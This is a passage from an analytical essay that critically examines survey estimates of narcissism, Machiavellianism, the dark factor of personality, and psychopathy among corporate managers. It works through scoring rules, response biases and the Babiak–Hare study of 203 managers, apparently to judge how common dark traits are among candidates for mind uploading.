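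By this rule, 6.2% of adults had the disorder at some point in their lives (7.7% of men and 4.8% of women). The standard error was 0.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from about 5.8% to 6.6%. When interviewers questioned some people twice, the two diagnoses agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that people gave consistent answers, but they could have misjudged their own empathy both times.

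The rate was 12.5% among black respondents and 5.0% among white respondents, which suggests that the questions may not have measured the same thing in everyone. Stinson and colleagues suggest that the manual's categories may take too little account of culture. If a question about deserving respect or special treatment means something different to people who have often been denied it, some of the people counted in the 6.2% don't have the disorder.

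### Age or generation

The rate also fell steeply with age, from 9.4% of people in their twenties to 7.1% at 30 to 44, 5.6% at 45 to 64, and 3.2% at 65 and over. This is odd for a lifetime diagnosis, whose rate should stay level or rise with age because someone who had the disorder at 25 should still count at 70.

Older respondents may have described their current selves, or forgotten what they were like when young. Or later generations may really be more narcissistic. Psychologists have argued about this since the 2000s, mostly using questionnaires completed by successive groups of students. Interviewing everyone at about the same time can't settle the argument, because the younger respondents also belong to later generations.

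Stinson and colleagues think the decline with age is at least partly real. They cite a follow-up of 20 patients with the disorder, about half of whom no longer met the criteria after three years. Such a small sample is weak evidence against a difference between generations. More recent diagnostic surveys would help, but there are few. National Elf Service's *A global perspective on personality disorders*, a commentary on a 2025 review of personality disorders worldwide, notes that the reviewers found no eligible data from after 2014.

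### One interview, two scoring rules

In *Revised NESARC personality disorder diagnoses*, Trull, Jahng and colleagues (2010) objected that the survey's original rule required five symptoms for a diagnosis but only one had to cause distress or impairment. Trull's team counted a symptom toward the five only if it came with significant distress or impairment.

Four invented respondents show the difference:

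| Respondent | Symptoms reported | Symptoms causing trouble | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | No disorder | No disorder |
| B | 7 | 1 | Disorder | No disorder |
| C | 7 | 5 | Disorder | Disorder |
| D | 4 | 4 | No disorder | No disorder |

The revised rule removes everyone like B. *What is malevolence?*, a long essay on dark traits and the long-term future, reports that the rule lowers the prevalence of narcissistic personality disorder to 1.0%. The essay gives the sample as 43,093, the number interviewed in the first wave. In a sample of 34,653, the rates before and after the revision correspond to roughly 2,100 and 350 people.

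A sixfold drop might suggest that narcissistic symptoms rarely cause trouble, but it doesn't follow. Suppose that each symptom a person reports has a probability *p* of causing trouble, independently of the others. Someone with exactly five symptoms then has these chances of a diagnosis:

Original rule: 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

Revised rule: *p*⁵

If *p* is 0.7, the first chance is 99.8% and the second is 16.8%, about a sixth as large. So even if most symptoms cause trouble, requiring all five to do so excludes most people who have only the minimum number. Someone with seven symptoms would pass the revised rule 65% of the time, because only five of the seven need to cause trouble. In reality, a person who reports trouble from one symptom is more likely to report it from another, which makes the drop smaller for any given *p*.

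The revised rule reduced the prevalence of narcissistic personality disorder proportionally more than that of personality disorders as a whole. The share of people with at least one personality disorder fell from 21.5% to 9.1%, a factor of 2.4. The overall decline was smaller partly because someone with two disorders still counts toward the total unless they lose both diagnoses. People may also find grandiosity less troubling than, for example, constant fear of rejection.

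The revised rule is stricter than DSM-IV, which requires that the symptoms lead to clinically significant distress or impairment but not that each one do so separately. The original rule is lax, because a person can meet it with one symptom that causes distress or impairment and four that don't. Other researchers have adopted the revised rule for later data. *Association of Borderline Personality Disorder Criteria With Suicide Attempts Among US Adults*, an analysis of the survey's third round, required impairment from every symptom of borderline personality disorder for the same reason.

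### What other surveys found

Trull and colleagues argue that their lower rates fit better with other surveys in the United States and Britain. In another American survey from the same decade, which used clinical interviews with a subsample to calibrate its screening questions, 9.1% of adults had some personality disorder. Only 1.5% had any of the four disorders in the group that includes narcissistic personality disorder.

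*What is malevolence?* reports that a meta-analysis by Winsper and colleagues (2020) put the worldwide prevalence of narcissistic personality disorder at 1.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 5.6%. The American survey was the largest sample in that average, and Winsper's team entered it at 1.0%. According to the essay, this is a substantial underestimate, which makes the pooled figure too low as well. The choice between 1.0% and 6.2% for the American survey is not the only problem, since the confidence interval is so wide. Earlier community surveys, many of them small and local, had produced estimates from 0% to 14.7%.

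The 2025 review *The global epidemiology of personality disorder* combined surveys from 28 countries, excluding those that relied on self-report questionnaires. It estimates that 5.2% of people in high-income countries and 4.1% elsewhere have any personality disorder at around age 43. The review also found signs of publication bias, which may have inflated these averages. The original American figure for narcissism alone, 6.2%, is higher than either average and very high compared with other diagnostic surveys of narcissism, where 1% to 2% looks more typical.

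### Grandiose and vulnerable narcissism

People diagnosed with narcissistic personality disorder can have quite different characters. Many researchers distinguish grandiose narcissism, which is confident, domineering and attention-seeking, from vulnerable narcissism, which combines self-importance with low self-esteem, envy and great sensitivity to criticism. Miller et al. (2018) describe antagonism towards other people as the core of both forms. Vulnerable narcissists have more psychological distress. Grandiose narcissism is more strongly linked to anger and aggression after a perceived slight, though vulnerable narcissists can react that way too.

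*Clinical Correlates of Vulnerable and Grandiose Narcissism* (Kaufman, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) cites statistical analyses in which the DSM-IV symptoms of narcissistic personality disorder mainly or entirely reflected grandiose narcissism. But the people the survey diagnosed often had other disorders too. Over their lifetimes, 55% had an anxiety disorder, half had a mood disorder such as depression, and 64% had a drug, alcohol or nicotine disorder. More than a third also qualified for borderline personality disorder, compared with 12% for antisocial personality disorder.

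Eaton, Rodriguez-Seijas and colleagues (2017) analysed the same survey in *Narcissistic Personality Disorder and the Structure of Common Mental Disorders* and found that narcissistic personality disorder fitted best among the disorders of distress. They want researchers to study the grandiose and vulnerable forms separately. The impairment requirement probably accounts for some of this mismatch between the symptoms and the people diagnosed. A miserable person with five narcissistic symptoms can easily name one that causes trouble, while a contented person with the same symptoms may not be able to. Someone inclined to say yes to interviewers' questions would also receive several diagnoses at once.

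### Which rule suits the question of power

Requiring distress or impairment makes sense when deciding who needs treatment, but it excludes some of the most worrying people when deciding who should have power. *What is malevolence?* argues that narcissists who are neither distressed nor impaired are more of a concern for the long-term future than those who are. Respondent A in the table, who has seven symptoms but reports no distress or impairment, has no disorder under either rule. If researchers dropped the requirement altogether, the rate would be higher than 6.2%.

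The survey also relied on respondents to report the trouble their narcissism caused, although much of the harm falls on others. Stinson and colleagues cite *Narcissistic personality disorder* (2007), a study of two clinical and mixed samples by Joshua Miller, Keith Campbell and Paul Pilkonis, as evidence that the disorder stands out from other personality disorders for the pain it causes people close to the narcissist. In the national survey, the disorder was more common among separated, divorced and widowed people (7.3%) than among married people (5.0%). This is consistent with strain on close relationships, but the survey can't show whether the disorder came before the end of the marriage.

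The diagnosed men were not very impaired either. Stinson's paper reports considerable disability among them, but after the researchers adjusted for other disorders and social background, narcissism lowered the men's scores for mental health and everyday functioning by less than one point, on scales with a standard deviation of 10. It had no significant effect on women's scores. Most of the suffering in the diagnosed group therefore seems to come from the other disorders.

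Impairment also depends on a person's position. An arrogant junior employee who exploits colleagues may lose the job, which counts as impairment. If the same person owned the company, the colleagues would leave instead, and the owner might not qualify for the diagnosis despite having the same personality. An uploaded copy with great power would face even less resistance, so it could have every symptom and still not count as disordered.

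This makes 1.0% a poor guide to how many possible templates are highly narcissistic. The 6.2% figure is more relevant but still doesn't measure this, because it includes many distressed people who would probably never seek power and leaves out narcissistic people who aren't distressed. A mild yes to an interviewer's question also counts much the same as an extreme case. A more useful survey would count symptoms without requiring impairment, measure their severity, and ask other people about the consequences.

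Questionnaires don't require impairment, which is one reason researchers use them, or ratings by observers, to study managers and American presidents. But their scores are not a substitute for a diagnosis. *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview* tested two narcissism questionnaires on 123 people who had an average of almost three psychiatric diagnoses each. Questionnaire scores shared only 9% to 25% of their variance with an interview diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder. Only 11 people had the disorder, so these figures are imprecise.

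Some narcissists would also be hard to recognise among volunteers for uploading. *What is malevolence?* describes communal narcissists, who have an inflated view of how caring and altruistic they are and may be drawn to projects that promise to do an exceptional amount of good. They could sincerely offer their own minds as the safest to copy. Neither scoring rule would flag them unless they also admitted that their symptoms had caused trouble.

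## Machiavellianism, sadism and the dark factor in questionnaire surveys

Machiavellianism is not a diagnosis and has no agreed scoring rule, whereas narcissistic personality disorder has two competing ones. Surveys can show how Machiavellianism scores are distributed, but anyone who reports what percentage of people are Machiavellian has chosen the cut-off themselves.

### Why nobody can count Machiavellians

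The usual T-score cut-offs don't solve the problem. In *Dark Triad and Resilience to Personal Loss*, a study of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, 608 people rated four statements about each trait from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The last two columns show the average rating that someone in this sample would need for a T score of 65 or 70.

| Trait | Average | Standard deviation | Rating at T 65 | Rating at T 70 |
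|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.17 | 1.80 | 4.87 | 5.77 |
| Psychopathy | 2.29 | 1.44 | 4.45 | 5.17 |
| Narcissism | 4.96 | 2.10 | 8.11 | 9.16 |

The midpoint of the scale is 5, so someone could reach T 65 for Machiavellianism while still disagreeing slightly, on average, with statements such as "I tend to manipulate others to get my way". Nobody could reach T 70 for narcissism, because the required rating is above the maximum of 9. If we instead classified everyone above the midpoint as a narcissist, that would include roughly half the sample, probably because few people mind admitting that they like to be admired.

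Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Planning ahead is supposed to distinguish Machiavellians from psychopaths, but *What is malevolence?* points out that the Mach-IV doesn't measure it. A newer inventory does, and *Climbing the Dark Ladder* describes its three dimensions as agency, antagonism and planfulness. A careful planner would therefore score higher on it than an equally cynical person who acts on impulse. Diao (2024), in *Reimagining malevolence*, reviews a long debate over whether Machiavellianism scales measure anything separate from psychopathy, and reports that attempts to separate sadism from psychopathy have mostly failed too.

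### How researchers extract the dark factor

Because these traits overlap, some researchers measure what they share. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018), in *The dark core of personality*, proposed that all dark traits are expressions of a shared tendency called the dark factor, or D. By their definition, D can include harming people for its own sake, and it comes with beliefs that justify the harm.

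The 2018 studies covered nine traits: egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement (persuading oneself that one's wrongdoing is acceptable), narcissism, psychological entitlement, psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness. The researchers analysed the answers with a bifactor model. It treats each answer as the sum of a general factor, a factor specific to the scale that the item belongs to, and error:

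answer = *a* × D + *b* × S + error

Here S is the specific factor, all the variables are measured in standard deviations, and D and S are uncorrelated. Suppose *a* is 0.6 for an item about spite and 0.5 for an item about entitlement. The two items come from different scales and share only D, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Two spite items with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4 also share S, so they would correlate more strongly, at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A computer program estimates the values of *a* and *b* that best reproduce all the correlations.

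The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* compares D to the general factor of intelligence, which Charles Spearman proposed about a century earlier after noticing that people who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others. But a general factor will appear in almost any set of positively correlated tests, whether the correlations have one cause or many overlapping ones. With dark traits, one cause could be candour. People who are more willing to admit to unpleasant things will score higher on all nine scales, even if they are no worse than anyone else.

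D is therefore more convincing if it predicts behaviour as well as what people say about themselves. Its developers report that it predicts dishonest and selfish behaviour, and that individual dark traits usually add nothing to the prediction once D is known. In three studies with over 66,000 participants from 38 countries, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2024), in *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences*, found that people with higher D scores tended to be further to the political right and to vote accordingly. They attribute this to beliefs that high D and right-wing politics have in common.

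These results suggest that D scores reflect more than candour. But many people are ruthless in some settings and considerate in others, so a trait that predicts average behaviour may not help much in predicting what a particular person would do with far more power than they have ever had.

### Is D just low agreeableness or low honesty-humility?

Psychologists already had names for something similar. Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, covers kindness, trust and cooperation. Honesty-humility, from a rival model with six traits, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. In 2018 Gordon Hodson and colleagues argued that low honesty-humility accounts for almost everything the dark triad traits have in common. Estimates of the shared variance go as high as 90%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019) list this overlap among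 the main criticisms of the dark triad. In *Selective Similarity Preference*, a study of what people want in a partner, agreeableness had the strongest and most consistent correlations with dark traits of any of the Big Five.

D's developers reply that it is distinct from both low agreeableness and low honesty-humility, and Horsten's (2023) doctoral thesis includes a paper on each comparison. Part of their case rests on Moshagen and Hilbig's definition, in which all dark traits combine self-interested behaviour that harms others with a belief that the harm is justified. A quarrelsome, suspicious person can be low in agreeableness without exploiting anyone, and a greedy, boastful person can be low in honesty-humility without wanting anyone to suffer. D, by contrast, also covers spite, in which people accept a loss to themselves in order to hurt someone else.

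The reply shows that the concepts differ, but when scores overlap this much, different questionnaires will mostly pick out the same people. When choosing a template, the label matters less than whether the person answered truthfully. The dispute also does not cover what distinguishes one dark trait from another. *On the (number of) aversive traits* suggests that they differ in the parts that are not harmful in themselves, such as the poor impulse control in psychopathy. Two people with the same D score could therefore differ greatly in how well they carry out a plan.

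### What 37,000 people said about themselves

Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, used seven samples totaling more than 165,000 people to develop questionnaires with 70, 35 and 16 items. The largest public dataset for the 16-item version, the D16, has answers from over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries, who rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *What is malevolence?* reports the following shares (statements paraphrased).

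| Statement | Dark answer | Mild | Strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would take a punch if someone I disliked would get two | Agree | 13.4% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree | 10.3% | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree | 8.2% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| I find it hard to see someone suffer | Disagree | 7.6% | 3.8% | 11.4% |
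| It is wise to keep information to use against people later | Agree | not given | 14.5% | not given |
| Most people deserve respect | Disagree | not given | 3.7% | not given |

These shares are unweighted, though weights are available to make each country's sample resemble its population. Each share is also based on answers to a single item from a scale whose items researchers designed to be added up.

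The essay takes the 16.7% as a sign that a worryingly large minority have sadistic preferences towards at least some people. The qualification "at least some" matters, because a person who agreed with the statement about hell might be thinking of someone who abused their child, and be gentle with everybody else. More respondents agreed with that statement than denied that hurting people would make them uncomfortable, so at least 4.9% of the sample agreed with it without denying such discomfort. The prospect of going to hell also means little to someone who doesn't believe in it. The item therefore probably measures hatred and a desire for revenge more than a general enjoyment of suffering. The D16's developers don't label it as a sadism item either.

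The wish for revenge is fairly common in other surveys too. In the 2021 round of the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of German households, about 12% of people agreed to some extent that they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong. Vengefulness would be dangerous in a powerful upload, but it is a different danger from sadism towards strangers.

The wording of the statements also affects the totals, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. This raises the first two totals in the table and lowers the next two, where the dark answer is to disagree.

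### The top 3% of visitors to the test's website

More than two million people have taken a D questionnaire on the researchers' website, which shows them how their score compares with others'. According to *What is malevolence?*, someone who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one, averaging 4 out of 5, scores at about the 97th percentile. About 3% of the people who take it therefore score at least that high, though some reach that score with a mixture of stronger and milder answers.

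This threshold is fixed, whereas a T score depends on how other people answered. Someone who averages 4 gave answers scored as dark to most of the questions. The 3% could have been 0.1% or 20%, so it is informative about the people who took the test.

However, those people chose to take it. Some may have done so because they or their partner worried about their character, while others may have liked the idea of a high score. People with no interest in personality tests or no internet access are missing. In one sample from the site, the average age was 30, which is young for an adult sample. The essay argues that the visitors are still probably more representative than the students and paid online workers in most psychology research. That may be true, since the sample included people from over 100 countries, but it was still not random, despite its size and variety.

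### How insincere answers inflate rare responses

Some respondents tick outrageous answers for fun. *What is malevolence?* uses 4% as an example, a figure that bloggers call the lizardman's constant, after a 2013 poll in which 4% of American voters said that lizard people control society. If a share *s* of respondents agree with a dark statement as a joke and a share *p* of the rest agree sincerely, the survey will show

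observed share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

With *s* at 4% and *p* at 1%, the observed share is 4.96%, about five times the share of people who really hold the view. But if the observed share is 16.7%, as for the statement about hell, the same formula gives a sincere share of 13.2%. Jokes on this scale could explain about a fifth of the agreement.

Estimates based on rare answers are much less reliable. Only 3.7% strongly disagreed that most people deserve respect, so if 4% of respondents gave the most extreme answer as a joke, they would more than account for that figure. People who tick boxes at random distort the estimate less, because only a fifth of them would pick any given answer. If they made up 4% of the sample, they would contribute 0.8 percentage points, and the sincere share would be about 3%.

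Random answers have even less effect on the 3% of website visitors who average 4 or more. Someone who answers all 16 items at random will usually average around 3, and has about three chances in a thousand of reaching 4. Deliberately dark answers have a larger effect, because someone who gives them will easily score above 4. If one visitor in a hundred did so, they would make up a third of the top group. The site asks people at the end whether to delete their answers from the research data, which should remove some of these visitors, though only those who say yes.

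### How under-reporting pulls the other way

People also deny dark traits that they have. *What is malevolence?* argues that respondents have more reasons to hide sadistic wishes than to invent them, so the survey figures are probably too low. Some lie because they are ashamed or want to seem decent, and others deceive themselves. In one study it cites, narcissistic people exaggerated their knowledge even in private. Anonymity gives people less reason to lie, but it doesn't prevent self-deception.

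Other evidence suggests that many people do know and admit what they are like. The essay cites a study of 259 couples in which women tended to rate their partners as less psychopathic than the men rated themselves. The two sets of ratings agreed least on manipulation, with a correlation of only 0.32. The men had apparently told researchers things that their partners hadn't noticed. But they had agreed to take part in a psychology study with their partners, and a man with a lot to hide might have refused.

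The same survey can contain both joke answers and false denials. The table assumes that 4% of respondents agree as a joke, and shows what the results would be if some of the people who really hold the view denied it.

| True share | Nobody denies it | A third deny it | Half deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 13.6% |

If fewer than 4% of people hold a view, the survey overstates their share however many of them deny it, because jokers alone contribute 4%. For a common view, denials can easily lower the figure by more than jokers raise it. The observed 16.7% for the statement about hell could come from a true share of 13% with no denials, or from a true share of 20% if a third of the people who felt that way denied it, and the answers don't show which is right.

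The essay's claim that such figures are underestimates is therefore plausible for the statements about hell and punches, but much less plausible for extreme answers that only 3 or 4% of people give. Those answers matter most when looking for someone unusually cruel. Researchers can estimate how many people are joking by adding absurd statements to a questionnaire, but they have no equally simple way to estimate how many are lying successfully. This difference will matter when people use survey figures as base rates for choosing a template.

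### Differences between countries

Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, analysed the website's D scores from 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and 144,576 people in the 50 American states. They combined corruption, income inequality, poverty and homicide rates from 2000 to 2004 into a single index for each place, as Dolan (2025) explains in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*. People in places with worse conditions tended to have higher D scores about 20 years later, across both countries and states.

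University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* lists Indonesia and Mexico among the countries with higher dark personality scores, and Denmark and New Zealand among those with lower ones. Among US states, Louisiana and Nevada scored higher than Utah and Vermont. The university describes the relation between these scores and societal conditions like corruption and inequality as moderate, but Zettler calls the correlation small in BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*.

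Other researchers found a similar pattern with democracy. Dolan (2025), in *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows*, describes a study by Craig Neumann, Scott Barry Kaufman and Leanne ten Brinke in which 247,981 people in 75 countries completed a 12-item dark triad questionnaire. People in more democratic countries reported lower levels of dark traits and more trust in others. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and income, and when they left out countries with very large samples, such as the United States and Brazil. The participants were again visitors to a personality-testing website, this time Kaufman's.

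Two different websites and questionnaires gave similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one test. But both samples could be biased in the same way. People who complete an online personality test in a poor country may differ more from their neighbours than those who do so in Denmark. Statements about seeing others suffer may also mean something different where people see suffering every day. Careless answers could contribute too, because they average about 3 on the five-point scale. If most people score below 3, a country with more careless respondents will appear darker.

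Even if the differences are real, their cause is uncertain. Zettler and colleagues think that people who grow up amid corruption and violence learn to put themselves first. They used conditions from 20 years earlier to reduce the chance that the personalities had caused the conditions. This helps only partly, because corruption and poverty tend to persist for decades. If selfish citizens made a country corrupt in the 1980s and raised selfish children, the same correlation would appear. A third factor, such as a civil war, could also have affected both the conditions and the personalities.

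The comparison between American states removes some of the differences in language and national institutions, but it doesn't show whether social conditions affect D or D affects social conditions. The researchers also didn't know how long people had lived in the place where they took the test. A study of migrants who left the same country at different ages would be more informative. If childhood conditions shape D, people who left a corrupt country as small children should score lower than those who left as adults, though families who emigrate with small children may differ in other ways.

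Nationality would be a poor guide to a candidate's character, whatever causes the differences between countries. Suppose that the average D score is 0.2 standard deviations higher in one country than in another, and that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both. If 2.3% of people in the country with the lower average score above a cutoff, 3.6% of people in the other country would too. But if we picked one person at random from each country, the person from the country with the higher average would score higher only 56% of the time.

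## The study of 203 American managers

In August 2002 Robert Hare gave a talk to the Canadian Police Association in St. John's, Newfoundland. When someone asked a question at the end, he replied, "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." The questioner was a journalist, and within days the international media had reported the remark.

Hare also wanted companies to screen their executives. According to HR Reporter's *Researcher says business should be screening for corporate psychopaths*, he complained that police officers and teachers are tested while people who handle hundreds of billions of dollars are not. Mendes (2002) adds in *Noted Canadian Expert Warns about ‘Corporate Psychopaths’* that Hare was developing a checklist for screening executives. But there was almost no evidence about how many executives were psychopaths, because companies rarely gave researchers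 access to their staff.

Hare published the first substantial data on psychopathy among managers in 2010, with Craig Neumann and Paul Babiak, a psychologist and management consultant. The claim that 3 to 4% of executives are psychopaths comes from this one study.

### How Babiak scored the managers

Babiak advised seven companies in the United States, the smallest with 150 employees and the largest with more than 40,000 worldwide. As part of this work, he assessed 203 people whom the companies had picked for management development, or training for bigger jobs. Their average age was 46, 78% were men, and nearly all had a university degree. The companies regarded 42% of them as "high potentials", people with exceptional talent who might rise far.

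He had far more evidence than interviewers usually get outside prisons. He met the managers face to face, watched them work in teams, and talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. The companies also let him see their personnel files, including background checks and security reports. In some cases he gathered information for up to two years before giving someone a PCL-R score.

His agreement with the companies barred him from telling anyone there exactly what he was researching, so the managers presumably didn't know he was rating them for psychopathy and couldn't tailor their answers to the test. They still had good reason to impress a consultant who had influence with their employer.

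Babiak left out two of the 20 items, revocation of conditional release and criminal versatility, because they did not apply to these managers. He then rescaled the total by the standard method:

PCL-R score = points on 18 items × 20 / 18

A manager therefore needed 27 of the 36 available points to reach the usual cut-off of 30.

### Eight people above the cut-off

Eight of the 203 managers (3.9%) scored 30 or more. If they were a random sample from a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's rate would be about 2% to 7.6%. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of this size would include eight or more people who scored that high only about once in 800 attempts, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the result.

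Most of the others had hardly any psychopathic traits. Four out of five scored between 0 and 3, and the average for the whole sample was 3.64, compared with about 22 for male offenders. The eight high scorers accounted for about a third of all the points, and without them the average would have been about 2.5.

The 3.9% depends partly on the rescaling. Leaving out the item on conditional release makes sense, since nobody can break the terms of a release from prison without having been there. But another rater might have given managers without a criminal record a zero for criminal versatility. With zeros on both items and no rescaling, a manager would have needed 30 of the remaining 36 points. Judging by the published scores of 33 and 34, only three people had that many, so the rate would have been 1.5%. Babiak followed the manual, so his figure isn't wrong, but another defensible choice would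 have more than halved it.

The distribution of scores is also odd. Only one manager scored between 25 and 29, while eight scored 30 or more. If psychopathy is a continuum, as taxometric studies suggest, we would expect more people just below the cut-off than above it, as in the pilot study of German-speaking prisoners. With so few people, the gap among the managers could be due to chance. It could also come from a halo effect, in which a rater who has decided someone is a psychopath scores them higher on every item.

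Babiak and colleagues report that scores on the different items agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.59 between items, and offer this in place of a second rater's scores. But the items would also agree if the rater's overall impression of a manager influenced the score he gave on each item, which is called a halo effect. Only an independent rater could have shown whether the agreement came from the managers' traits or from the way they were scored.

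### Comparison with the public

No large sample of the public had taken the full PCL-R, so Babiak and his co-authors compared the managers with the 514 American adults whom Neumann and Hare had studied using the 12-item version. They multiplied each manager's score by 24/40 to convert it to the shorter version's scale.

| Score on the 24-point scale | Managers | American community sample |
|---|---|---|
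| Average | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| 13 or more | 5.9% (12 people) | 1.2% (6 people) |
| 18 or more | 3.0% (about 6 people) | 0.2% (1 person) |

The managers scored slightly lower on psychopathy than the community sample on average, but a larger share of them had very high scores. A company that screens out ordinary irresponsibility but lets through a few skilled manipulators would produce this pattern. At the higher cut-off, the rate among managers was about 15 times the rate in the community sample, but this ratio is very imprecise because it rests on six managers and one person in the community sample. A simple 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to more than 100, and one more case in the community sample would have halved the ratio.

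The paper reports that 3% of the managers reached the equivalent cut-off on the shorter scale, but the figure should be 3.9%. A score of 30 on the full scale converts to exactly 18 on the shorter one, so all eight managers above the PCL-R cut-off should have reached both cut-offs. This unexplained discrepancy is why some writers quote 3% and others 4%.

In a comment on Language Log's *Bible Science stories, revisited*, the linguist Mark Liberman objects that researchers had measured the two groups differently and that apparently nobody knew how valid the conversion was. His objection is serious, because the 12-item version includes an item on adult antisocial behaviour, on which most managers would probably have scored zero, whereas the converted scores came from totals that left out two of the items on crime. The amount of evidence also differed, since Babiak could ask a manager's subordinates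 about lies and bullying that a stranger conducting an interview would never hear about.

Men made up 78% of the managers but only 38% of the community sample. If psychopathy is 2.7 times as common in men, as the pooled studies of the public suggest, this difference alone would make the rate among managers about 1.4 times as high. The managers were also about 15 years older on average, which should have lowered their scores. Neither difference explains more than a small part of a ratio of 15, but the difference in evidence might explain a good part of it.

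### Rank

The correlation between PCL-R score and rank was only 0.02, and high potentials scored no higher than the rest. If psychopathy helped people rise, senior managers should have had higher scores. The table shows where the nine people with scores of 25 or more worked.

| Position | People in the sample | Scored 25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, president or division president | 21 | 0 |
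| Vice-president | 51 | 2 |
| Director | 41 | 2 |
| Manager or supervisor | 42 | 2 |
| Other management | 3 | 1 |
| Not in management | 45 | 2 |

The paper gives the positions of only seven of the nine. The table counts the other two as outside management, which is an assumption. The paper argues that psychopaths can reach senior positions, so it would surely have mentioned a high-scoring chief executive.

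The sample therefore provides very little evidence about chief executives. If one in ten chief executives scored 25 or more, a random group of 21 would still include nobody with such a score about one time in nine. If the share were one in five, the figure in a better-known claim, the chance would be below 1%. But these 21 were not a random group, and some of them ran only a division.

Babiak and colleagues conclude that most of the high scorers held high-ranking executive positions, but only four of the nine were directors or vice-presidents. Fradera (2013) goes further in *Workplace psychopathy*, a summary of a review by Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld, stating that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. The correlation of 0.02 contradicts this. A more accurate reading is that people with high scores could still reach middle or senior management, but their scores did not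 visibly help them get there.

### What colleagues and bosses thought

Many of the companies collected "360-degree" ratings, in which five to ten people who worked with a manager anonymously assessed that manager. The managers usually chose these people. Managers' immediate bosses gave most of the annual performance appraisals. One or both kinds of assessment were available for 140 of the 203 managers.

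| Rating | Correlation with PCL-R score |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Team player | −0.71 |

Managers with higher psychopathy scores made a good impression when they talked, but their colleagues found them hard to work with and their bosses thought they did the job badly. Even so, some were on their company's list of future leaders. The paper suggests that executives mistake charm for charisma, lack of emotion for toughness, and vague, unrealistic goals for vision.

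Whoever chooses a template will probably be in the same position as the executives who draw up such lists, meeting candidates at their most persuasive. The people who worked under a candidate for years are likely to know more. These companies already had those people's opinions on file, but the executives ignored them.

A correlation of −0.71 is very large for personality research, and part of it may come from overlapping sources. Company staff produced the ratings separately from the PCL-R scores, but Babiak had interviewed the managers' bosses, colleagues and subordinates before he scored anyone. A subordinate who told him that a manager was callous and manipulative might also have filled in the form that rated the same manager a poor team player.

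These are also rank correlations, from a sample in which four-fifths of the people scored between 0 and 3, so they depend heavily on differences between managers with no psychopathic traits and managers with one or two. They may be useful in hiring, but the only evidence about psychopaths is the comparison of the nine people who scored 25 or more with everyone else. Colleagues rated the nine significantly better at communication and significantly worse on everything else, which would include the strategic thinking and creativity that seemed to go with psychopathy in the sample as a whole.

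During the study, the companies disciplined two high scorers and put them on probation, one for a conflict with his boss and the other for poor technical work. Both kept their jobs for the time being and took legal action against their employers. The companies dismissed two other people for poor performance, neither of whom had scored high.

### One rater and seven clients

The most serious weakness is that almost everything depends on Babiak's judgement. He discussed some of the scores with Hare and, where necessary, with another psychologist trained in the PCL-R, but nobody else rated the managers independently. He also knew which of them were successful and which had annoyed their colleagues. In 2006 he and Hare had published *Snakes in Suits*, a book about psychopaths at work, and by 2010 they were preparing a commercial test to help companies detect them. He may still have scored fairly,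 but a rater who expects to find a few psychopaths among managers may count someone whom another rater would consider only arrogant and bad-tempered. If he was wrong about four of the eight, the rate falls to 2%.

Some managers' scores could also have been too low. A skilled manipulator might have charmed Babiak as well as the executives, and colleagues might have been afraid to complain.

The sample was not random either. The companies were Babiak's clients, and some had called him in partly to help teams with falling morale, where difficult managers may be more common. But a company with a lot to hide would probably have refused to take part. The paper does not report how the eight high scorers were spread across the seven companies. If several worked for the same company, the interval of 2% to 7.6% is too narrow.

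The authors acknowledge most of this, listing the single rater and the lack of random selection as limitations. They recommend using the 12-item version directly in future so that researchers can compare managers with the public. They consider their sample reasonably representative of people companies pick for management development, but leave open whether the results apply to anyone else.

### How the figure spread

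Few people who repeat the figure mention these cautions. The Week's *Is your boss a psychopath?* reported that one in 25 business managers and executives had psychopathic traits, compared with one in 100 people overall. Hare was already using the 1% estimate for the population in 2002. Dividing 3 or 4% by 1% gives the popular claim that psychopathy is three or four times as common among managers, but the paper's comparison with the community sample does not include that ratio.

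Ivey's *Are Psychopaths Responsible for the Financial Crisis* (2012), a business-school article, gives 3% as the result on the PCL-R itself, but that figure comes from the converted scores. Other writers apply the result to wider groups than the one studied. *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* cites the study as evidence of a threefold rate in the "business workforce", and the blog post *The Corporation as Psychopath* (2026) still applies a rate three to four times the general one to corporate managers as a whole.

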